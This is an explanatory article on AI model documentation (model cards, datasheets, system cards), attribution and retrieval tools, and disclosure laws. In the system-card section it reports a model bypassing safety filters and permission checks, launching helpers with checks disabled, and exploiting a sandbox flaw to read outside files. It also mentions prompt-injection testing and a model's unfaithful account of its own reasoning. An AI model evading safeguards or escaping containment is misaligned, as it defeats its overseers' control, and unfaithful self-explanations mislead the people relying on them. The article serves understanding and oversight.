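# Model documentation and retrieval tools for AI transparency: how they work and what the evidence shows

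## What documentation and retrieval tools are meant to reveal

Model documentation is the written record that developers make of an AI model and usually publish in part. Its common forms are the model card, a structured document on a model's intended uses, test results, training data and limits; the datasheet, which covers how and why a dataset was made; and the system card, a longer report on a deployed product and its safeguards. Retrieval tools search a model's training data or an outside collection for documents related to a question or to text the model has written. Users, buyers and regulators use both to understand what a model does, because the model itself is close to impossible to interpret directly.

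### What a trained model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and computing again. The computation passes through many layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, its *weight*, that sets its strength. Developers set the weights by training the model, not by choosing each number by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text. In *pre-training*, they run the model over this text for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions when they are poor. In *post-training*, they refine the model using chosen examples and rewards for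 the answers they prefer. They then combine the model with other software, such as content filters and web access, to make a *system* that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models.

Suppose someone taking lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist first. The program's code doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, because it only specifies which multiplications and additions to perform, and it would be the same if the model had been trained only on poetry. Whatever the model has learned about ibuprofen is in its weights, which are unlabeled. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) puts the number of weights in a large model at hundreds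 of billions or even more than a trillion. If a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can run the model and reproduce the answer, which is useful but doesn't explain why the model gave it.

Even developers do not fully understand how their models work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do. The method it presented for looking inside a model captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words.

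### Three questions under one word

People usually discuss these matters under the heading of transparency, a word with no agreed definition, as Liao and Wortman Vaughan note. The word covers at least three different questions. The first is how people made the model, including what text they used, what they filtered out, and which answers they rewarded. The second is how the model behaves, including what it can do, how often it is wrong, and about what. The third is how it computes a particular output, such as a warning about kidneys in response to a question about ibuprofen.

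A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. Suppose a developer reported that its model gives correct advice on 95 per cent of questions about drug interactions. That figure describes the model's behaviour, but two quite different computations could produce it. The model might have specific information about ibuprofen and lisinopril. Or it might warn about nearly any pair of drugs, because its training text is full of cautious medical advice, and score well because the test contained few harmless pairs. Anyone who wants to predict the model's next answer needs to know which, since a model of the second sort will raise false alarms when people ask about drugs that are safe to take together.

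Published schemes draw these distinctions differently. Liao and Wortman Vaughan separate *functional* understanding, of what a model can do, from *mechanistic* understanding, of how it works. They see reports on models as serving mainly the first and explanation techniques as serving mainly the second. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of work on where training data comes from, treats transparency as openness, meaning that the developer discloses the weights and users can observe everything around the model, such as filters and calls to other tools. By that standard, a model could be fully transparent even if nobody could explain its answer on ibuprofen. The survey therefore uses a separate term, explainability, for producing reasons that people can understand.

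Documentation directly covers how a model was made and how it behaves. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed schemes and 22 empirical studies. They found that organisations could record the data, the model, the whole system and the processes behind them, such as how people labelled training examples and which legal or ethical reviews took place. The record of processes may be the most valuable part, because nobody can work it out later from the finished components. Documents have so far revealed little about a model's computation. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found no information on explainability in any of the published cards it examined.

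Even when an internal record is complete, outsiders may not see it, as Winecoff and Bogen point out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies against 100 disclosure criteria, and the average score was about 40. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the criteria changed in between, so the drop partly reflects a different test. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, which limits retrieval as well as documentation, because outsiders cannot search data they cannot get.

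Where developers release the training data, searching it shows what text the model could learn from, which is one part of how the model was made. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses search differently. The system fetches documents when the user asks a question, and the model answers with those documents in its input, often adding citations. This helps the reader check the answer against outside sources. Strictly, it doesn't answer any of the three questions about the model, although it may be what a person asking about a headache cares about most. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end-users, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. All three groups named accuracy and the privacy of their data as top priorities when using AI. Builders were more likely than end-users to prioritize understanding how AI works.

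Neither documentation nor retrieval tools directly address how a model computes its output, though it can be tempting to treat a model card, a match or a citation as if it explained this.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausible* explanations, which convince people, from *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Later work on citations has adopted this distinction. For example, a developer could train a second program on human-written explanations and have it comment on a model's decisions. The comments would probably sound sensible, but nothing would tie them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that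 case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to discount it.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed, even in simple arithmetic. Anthropic traced the steps inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and the two then combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method also works, so someone reading only the conversation would have no reason to doubt the explanation. Anthropic suspects that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, and learned to do sums separately. The tracing method may introduce artefacts, so the two-path account is itself an approximation.

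Asking readers whether an explanation seems right therefore does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. The two also imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

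Intervention is a more direct test. If an explanation marks certain words as decisive, an experimenter can erase them and see whether the output changes. Such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, which is open to question. And since every explanation simplifies, some mismatch with the real process is inevitable. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful.

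### Sources that support an answer and sources that caused it

Retrieved documents raise much the same problem. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that two groups of researchers were using "attribution" to mean different things.

*Corroborative attribution* points to a source that supports an output. The test is whether the source contains the same words as the output, paraphrases its claim, or logically implies it. The source can come from anywhere, and the model plays no part in the comparison. A supporting source alone therefore explains little about the model, because it would corroborate the same sentence equally well if another model had written it.

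*Contributive attribution* identifies a source that caused or helped cause an output. Worledge and colleagues confine it to training data and compare the answers of two models to the same question, one trained on the full dataset and the other on the same dataset without one document. One definition measures the document's contribution by how much removing it changes the *loss* on the original answer, a measure of how improbable that answer is under the model. The other counts the document as a contributor if the retrained model's answer no longer supports the original one. In their example, the original model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. The document contributed if the model trained without it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if it answers "3,475,000 metres", which is the same length in different units.

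The second definition is clear, but retraining a large model once for every document is impractical, so working methods estimate the comparison instead. The definition can also miss the sources of common knowledge. If thousands of pages warn against taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, removing any single page would probably leave the model's answer unchanged. No page would then count as a contributor, even though the model presumably learned the warning from them collectively.

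The two kinds of attribution can identify different documents. Worledge and colleagues note that methods that estimate influence sometimes flag training texts with no visible connection to the output's subject. Developers still want to find causes because they can act on them. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracing behaviour to training examples to study how harmful behaviour emerges and to assemble safer training data.

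### One medical answer, looked up in three places

Suppose the person with the headache can consult a model card and a set of citations, and can search the training data.

The card gives general facts about the model. It might state that the developer does not intend the model to replace medical advice, and give a score on a set of medical exam questions. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 44 per cent of end-users who imagined a health query put limits on use among the three features they would find most useful, compared with 12 per cent for a low-stakes task. Yet only 32 per cent of end-users were aware of model cards. The exam score is harder to use, because results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A card for the model may also leave out the filters and search functions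 of the system around it. The card was finished before anybody asked about ibuprofen, so it contains nothing about this particular answer.

The search requires the developer to have released the training data, as the Allen Institute for AI has done for its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool in *OLMoTrace* that compares an answer with the full training text of such a model, some 4.6 trillion tokens in one case. It returns stretches of the answer that occur there word for word, along with the documents that contain them. For the ibuprofen answer, the documents might be a hospital leaflet, a forum post and a page that quotes the warning in order to dispute it. The reader learns that the phrase was in the training data. Whether the model got it from those documents is a contributive question, which matching words cannot settle. A leaflet that made the same point in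 other words might have influenced the answer more, and the search would miss it. A match also doesn't establish that the answer is correct, since the forum post could be wrong. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

The citations lead to documents outside the model, perhaps a public health service's page on lisinopril. The reader can check the warning against that page. This is corroboration, and it is what matters for deciding whether to take the tablet. Worledge and colleagues write that in medicine, clinicians need evidence for an answer, while a developer investigating a wrong answer needs the training documents that contributed to it. The cited page may not have influenced the answer. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the passage supports the claim and faithful only if the passage also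 influenced the claim. In the larger models they tested, answers from memory carried citations about as often as answers drawn from the passages.

Audits of published documents can show what developers disclose, and studies of writers and readers can show whether people manage to use that information. Cases from deployed models can show whether someone who read the documentation could have foreseen what happened. Tests in which the cause is known can establish whether a retrieved or cited text shaped an output, and experiments on users can establish whether such texts improve people's judgement. Only measurements inside a model give direct evidence of whether its stated reason matches its computation.

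## What model cards, datasheets and system cards contain

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for each released model. Until then, people had compared models mainly by their scores on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). Those scores could hide serious failures. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Any documentation that developers supplied had given buyers little warning of these failures.

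### The nine parts of a model card

The proposed card opens with *model details*, which cover who built the model and when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions. A hospital can use these to check whether a known bug affects the version it runs, or whether the organisation vouching for the model also sells it. *Intended use* covers the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses they rule out, so a buyer can reject an unsuitable model before looking at its scores. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing excluded uses partly from warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample entries rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens.

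*Factors* are conditions that may change how well the model works, such as the age or skin type of the person in a photograph, the camera, or the lighting. Developers list the factors they consider relevant and, separately, those they tested. In a sample card for a program that detects smiles, Mitchell and colleagues listed race and skin type as relevant but tested only gender and age, because no public collection of smiling faces had labels for the other factors. The card shows anyone planning to use the detector on a varied population which tests they still have to run.

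Under *metrics*, developers explain which kinds of error they measured and why. For a model that gives drug advice, the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless drug pairs that set off a warning. Reporting it would expose a model that scores well by warning about nearly every pair. The operators of a surveillance system may care most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may care most about false matches. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers list all the error rates and explain which ones they put first.

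The *evaluation data* part describes the test set, so that readers can judge how closely it resembles their own situation. The *training data* part should ideally give the same detail about the training set. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that companies may keep this secret, but asked them to disclose at least the balance of groups in the data. *Quantitative analyses* contains the results. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, possible harms, and whether the model could inform decisions about health or safety, which helps readers decide how much human checking to add. The card ends with *caveats and recommendations*, such as groups missing from the test set, which a careful buyer can use as a checklist before going further.

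### Why an average is not enough

Most of what is new in the proposal concerns how developers should report results. Suppose a developer tests a drug-advice model on 1,000 questions, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish. In a *disaggregated evaluation*, the developer reports the results for each language as well as the average.

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | 95% interval (approx.) |
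|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% | 96–98% |
| Spanish | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 61–79% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 57 | 94.3% | 93–96% |

The average is each group's accuracy weighted by its share of the test: 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.943. Spanish questions make up only a tenth of the test, so they have little effect on the average, which would still be 87.3 per cent if the model got all of them wrong. But they account for more than half of the model's errors.

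The average also depends on the mix of questions the developer chose. A clinic where half the patients ask in Spanish should expect 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 83.5 per cent, but it can work that out only if the card gives the two figures separately.

Accuracy figures are less certain for groups with fewer questions. The last column uses a standard approximation, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of questions. With only 100 Spanish questions, the model's true accuracy in Spanish could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 79 per cent. This range is far below the English figure, but a gap of four or five points on a test this size could have been due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to provide such intervals where they can.

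Model cards are also meant to report results for combinations of factors, called *intersectional* results. Suppose 50 of the 100 Spanish questions concern patients over 65, and the model gets 25 of those right, compared with 45 of the 50 about younger patients. The overall score of 70 per cent then hides the difference between 50 per cent for older patients and 90 per cent for younger ones. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who discussed a failed lawsuit of 1976 against General Motors. The company's secretaries were all white, and its Black factory workers were all men. The judges reasoned that because it employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, it could not be discriminating against Black women. Finer splits leave fewer cases in each group, which makes the results less certain. The confidence interval for the 50 questions about older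 patients is about 28 points wide.

The smile detector wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups, and it tended to miss the smiles of men in general. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it might suit an app that picks out fun moments but perhaps not one for a diverse audience. Their other sample card covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated such terms more evenly, so a website still running version 1 would have a reason to upgrade. However, the test sentences were templates with the identity words swapped in, and they covered only a narrow range of comments.

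Such results help only if the developer reports them honestly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity. They doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended combining cards with outside audits.

### Datasheets and machine-readable records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern et al., 2018) proposed a similar record for data, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. Its questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life.

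The *motivation* questions cover who created the dataset, why, and who funded it, so a reader can look for conflicts of interest. *Composition* covers what the dataset contains, how representative it is, what is missing, and whether anyone could identify the people in it, which helps a developer judge whether the data resembles what a model will process in use. *Collection process* covers how and when people gathered the data, what the collectors earned, and whether the people described in it consented. The dates matter for subjects like medicine, where advice changes, and whether a company can use the data may depend on consent.

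*Preprocessing* covers what the creators removed or altered. If they reduced each text to counts of how often each word appears, for example, nobody can use the result for a task that depends on word order. *Uses* lists tasks people have already used the dataset for and tasks they should not use it for. *Distribution* covers licences and export restrictions, and *maintenance* covers who will correct errors.

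Gebru and colleagues refined the datasheet questions for about two years, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. They reworded questions that encouraged yes-or-no answers. They also dropped a separate section on law and ethics, because teams were more likely to answer those questions at the relevant stage of their work. The researchers did not want software to fill in datasheets, because a datasheet's main purpose for dataset creators is to make them think about what they are doing.

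Software can process documentation more easily if it is *machine-readable*, meaning that facts are stored in fixed fields with agreed names and units. Model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, can begin with labelled fields such as licence, language and training datasets, which visitors can use to filter models. Programs can also compare scores or flag missing entries. If the record includes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files, a program can check that a downloaded copy is the version the card describes. Mitchell and colleagues suggested adding a slider to digital cards so that readers could vary the score at which a model raises an alarm and see how the error rates change. These features don't establish that the entries are true, and fixed fields are better for recording a licence than for explaining the reasons behind a design choice.

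### From models to systems

It is fairly easy to list the uses of a smile detector because it does only one job. A general-purpose language model answers questions on almost anything, and what users receive depends heavily on the software around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has extra safeguards that block some requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. A card that described only the weights would be the same for both products, so a biologist could not learn from it which one would answer a question about viruses.

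A model's behavior also depends on its instructions and interface. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds safety instructions to the *system prompt*, text the model receives before the user's question, and these improved its handling of harmful requests. Anthropic also ran separate tests in coding, computer use and web browsing for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Throughout the card, Anthropic notes which product it tested. Readers need to check this, because a dangerous ability measured in Mythos 5.1 may be hard for an ordinary user of Fable 5.1 to reach.

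### A system card from September 2026

The Fable and Mythos 5.1 card runs to about 210 pages, compared with one or two for the original model card. About half a page covers training data. Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public internet data, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. It says that its web crawler follows website owners' instructions and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The half page names no dataset, and a reader could answer few of a datasheet's questions from it.

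Anthropic devotes most of the card to tests. It begins with *risk thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability. Anthropic uses them in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling catastrophic risks. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model.

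A test score alone does not settle whether a model has reached a risk threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because models now score near the top of that test and because its targets were simulated people.

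The safety tests also cover more ordinary misuse. Anthropic measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, and how well the safeguards stopped people from using that ability. It also tested responses on child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

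The longest part is the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, including when it works with little supervision. Anthropic tested the model in simulated scenarios and monitored its use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started helper programs with such checks switched off. Anthropic judged that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. It raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also analysed the model's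 *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

The capability tests that follow cover subjects from software engineering to organic chemistry. The healthcare results, which are relevant to the person asking about ibuprofen, take up less than two pages. A finding about honesty may be more useful to that person. When answering factual questions without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

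Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, includes a contribution from METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or assess the model's alignment, so its contribution does not confirm those parts of the card.

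A card can also contain results that complicate a developer's summary. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated alignment audit. The card reports that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. The two results are compatible because the audit covers a much wider range of behaviour. Someone deciding whether to give the model access to a company's computers would want to know both.

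Outsiders can disagree with a developer about thresholds even when they have the full card. After Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but asked what result would have crossed it. He rejected Anthropic's judgement on another threshold, on AI speeding up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and possibly up to three times faster. That estimate was for a different, internal model, but Mowshowitz considered the two models reasonably close in ability.

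### What the law requires, and who may see it

Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily, but some of their contents are now compulsory. Article 53(1)(a) and (b) of the European Union's AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for regulators and for *downstream* firms, which build products on those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form for meeting these duties, the *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes on the form show whether each entry is meant for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms.

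| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Broad range | Broad range |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
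| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Providers must give downstream firms the entries meant for them without waiting for a request. Regulators receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, for itself or for a national authority. The request must give a legal basis and cover only what is strictly necessary. No entries are marked for the public, which instead gets a separate summary of the training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish this summary, and the AI Office has issued a template for it. The form and the template use the same categories of data, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The form has entries for the size and character of the test data but none for test scores, so a downstream clinic that wanted accuracy figures for Spanish would have to get them some other way.

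Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency rules. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation measures if they meet certain conditions, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The duties took effect in August 2025. The AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

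California relies more on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and has stricter rules for large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card or model card that contains this information counts as the report. Developers must also submit summaries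 of their risk assessments for models they use internally, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, according to the introductory digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same reporting rules. Every covered developer must publish the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The risk summaries required of large developers concern only catastrophes. The Act defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds,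 such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. A developer could therefore comply without publishing anything about how often, or to whom, its model gives wrong medical advice.

Within that narrow field, the Act does address the worry about honest reporting that Mitchell and colleagues raised. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The original version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the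 full text for five years.

Other information goes only to New York State. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, and large developers must normally send the office summaries every three months of the risks from their internal use of models. The state legislature exempted the incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests. From 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report containing anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

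## How retrieval tools find related text

Few people will read a 210-page system card in full, and nobody could read a training set of several trillion tokens. Retrieval tools search these texts and return the parts that best match a query. They differ mainly in whether they look for similar meaning, some of the same words, or the same words in the same order. Each kind of search misses text that another would find, so someone who finds nothing needs to know which kind they ran.

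### Searching by meaning

A *vector database* finds texts that are close in meaning to a query. To fill one, the software first splits each document into *chunks*, passages short enough to deal with one subject. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026), for example, uses a copy of Wikipedia cut into passages of 100 tokens. A cut can separate a sentence from context it needs. If a leaflet names lisinopril at the end of one chunk and warns against taking ibuprofen "with this medicine" at the start of the next, the second chunk doesn't identify the medicine. Developers often let neighbouring chunks overlap to reduce this problem.

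An *embedding model* then turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a list of typically about a thousand to four thousand numbers that represents the text. The numbers have no assigned meanings. The model learns to produce them from pairs of texts that belong together. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, trained one to find the sources of computer code, adjusting it so that a 60-token fragment got an embedding similar to that of the longer snippet it came from and dissimilar to those of other snippets. Which texts get similar embeddings therefore depends on the training pairs, so a model trained on code may be poor at matching medical questions to leaflets.

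Finally, the database arranges the embeddings in an *index* so that it can search them quickly. When someone enters a query, the same embedding model converts it into numbers, and the database returns the chunks with the nearest embeddings.

"Nearest" often means having the highest *cosine similarity*. This treats each embedding as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows, ignoring their lengths, as *Knowledge Retrieval Based on Generative AI* (2025) explains. For a query q and a document d, the formula is:

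cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in d and adding up the results gives q · d. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the query at (1, 0), document A at (0.8, 0.6) and document B at (0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. The similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 for A and 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6 for B, so the database ranks A first. Doubling A to (1.6, 1.2) would leave its similarity at 0.8, because its direction would not change.

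A similarity score only ranks documents against each other under one embedding model, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a document has an 80 per cent chance of being relevant. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, the database returns its nearest chunks even when it holds nothing on the subject.

### What a faster search gives up

The simplest way to find the nearest embeddings is to compare the query with all of them. The training data for one OLMo model contains about 3.2 billion documents. Even if each document had only one embedding of 1,024 numbers, one query would take more than three trillion multiplications. Large databases therefore use *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which examines only part of the collection and may miss some of the nearest items.

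One common method groups the embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query. Another, called HNSW, links each embedding to its near neighbours and to a few distant ones, in a network with several layers. According to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), the search starts in the top layer and keeps moving to a linked embedding closer to the query. When no linked embedding is closer, the search drops to the layer below and continues. The operator can make the search keep more candidates, which makes it slower but more complete. The choice of index also depends on available memory, which *The Faiss library* (2024), a guide to a widely used set of search tools from Meta, treats as the first consideration.

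The usual measure of completeness is *recall@k*, the share of the true k nearest items that the search returns. Operators tend to tune an index until its average recall reaches a target, but this average can hide failures, just as a model's average accuracy can. In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned several indexes to an average recall of 99 per cent. The indexes still missed at least two of the 100 nearest items for 5 to 19 per cent of ordinary queries. Queries that differed from the stored data, such as text used to search for images, missed the 99 per cent target far more often, and between 51 and 99.6 per cent of them did so when Loh and Lee had no past queries to tune with. In one index, the share of queries below target rose from 13.5 to 22.3 per cent after five rounds of inserting and deleting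 10 per cent of the items.

Most of these queries may have missed only a few items, but some searches fail completely. Loh and Lee cite an earlier test of an index with an average recall of 90 per cent, in which 4.8 per cent of queries returned none of the right items. They consider occasional misses tolerable in RAG, where a different passage is often just as useful. Misses are more serious for someone checking whether a training set contains a particular private letter. Loh and Lee's own method limits the chance of falling short on each individual query, but it took about 2.5 times as long per query as a tuned HNSW index.

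Even perfect recall would only mean finding the nearest embeddings, which may not belong to the most relevant documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that embeddings of a given size cannot single out every possible set of documents. Suppose a search should be able to return any k documents from a collection of n, with each wanted document scoring at least 2γ higher than every unwanted one. Each set of k documents then needs its own query embedding, and these query embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Only so many of them fit into a space of d dimensions, where d is the number of numbers in each embedding. This gives the limit:

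C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With γ at 0.1, a search tool needs at least 425 numbers per embedding to be able to return any set of 100 documents from a million, and at least 3,296 to return any set of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers. The proof doesn't cover searches that are allowed some mistakes, and few users would need every possible combination.

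Weller and colleagues also ran a practical test with 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Each query asked who liked a certain thing, and two descriptions were correct. The embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results. Embedding size can't fully explain this. In a version with only 46 descriptions, embeddings of 12 numbers were enough when the researchers optimised them directly for the test, yet real models with far larger embeddings still made mistakes. BM25, a much older method that doesn't use embeddings, scored almost perfectly on the full test.

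### Searching by shared words

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It adds up a score for each query word, t, that occurs in the document:

score = Σ IDF(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl))

IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

*IDF* (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. It compares N, the number of documents in the collection, with n, the number that contain the word. The score also depends on *tf*, the number of times the word occurs in the document. Each repetition raises the score by less than the one before, and the score never exceeds the word's IDF. The fraction dl/avdl is the document's length divided by the average length, and it lowers the score of long documents, which contain more words of every kind. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetitions stop mattering, and b controls how much length matters. Values of 1.2 to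 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b work reasonably well in many collections.

Suppose 1,000 pages in a collection of a million contain "lisinopril" and 200,000 contain "safe". The two words' IDFs are about 6.9 and 1.4. With k₁ at 1.5, a page of average length that mentions lisinopril once scores 6.9 × 1/2.5, or about 2.8. A page of the same length that uses "safe" ten times scores 1.4 × 10/11.5, or about 1.2. With b at 0.75, the lisinopril page's score would fall to 1.9 if it were twice the average length.

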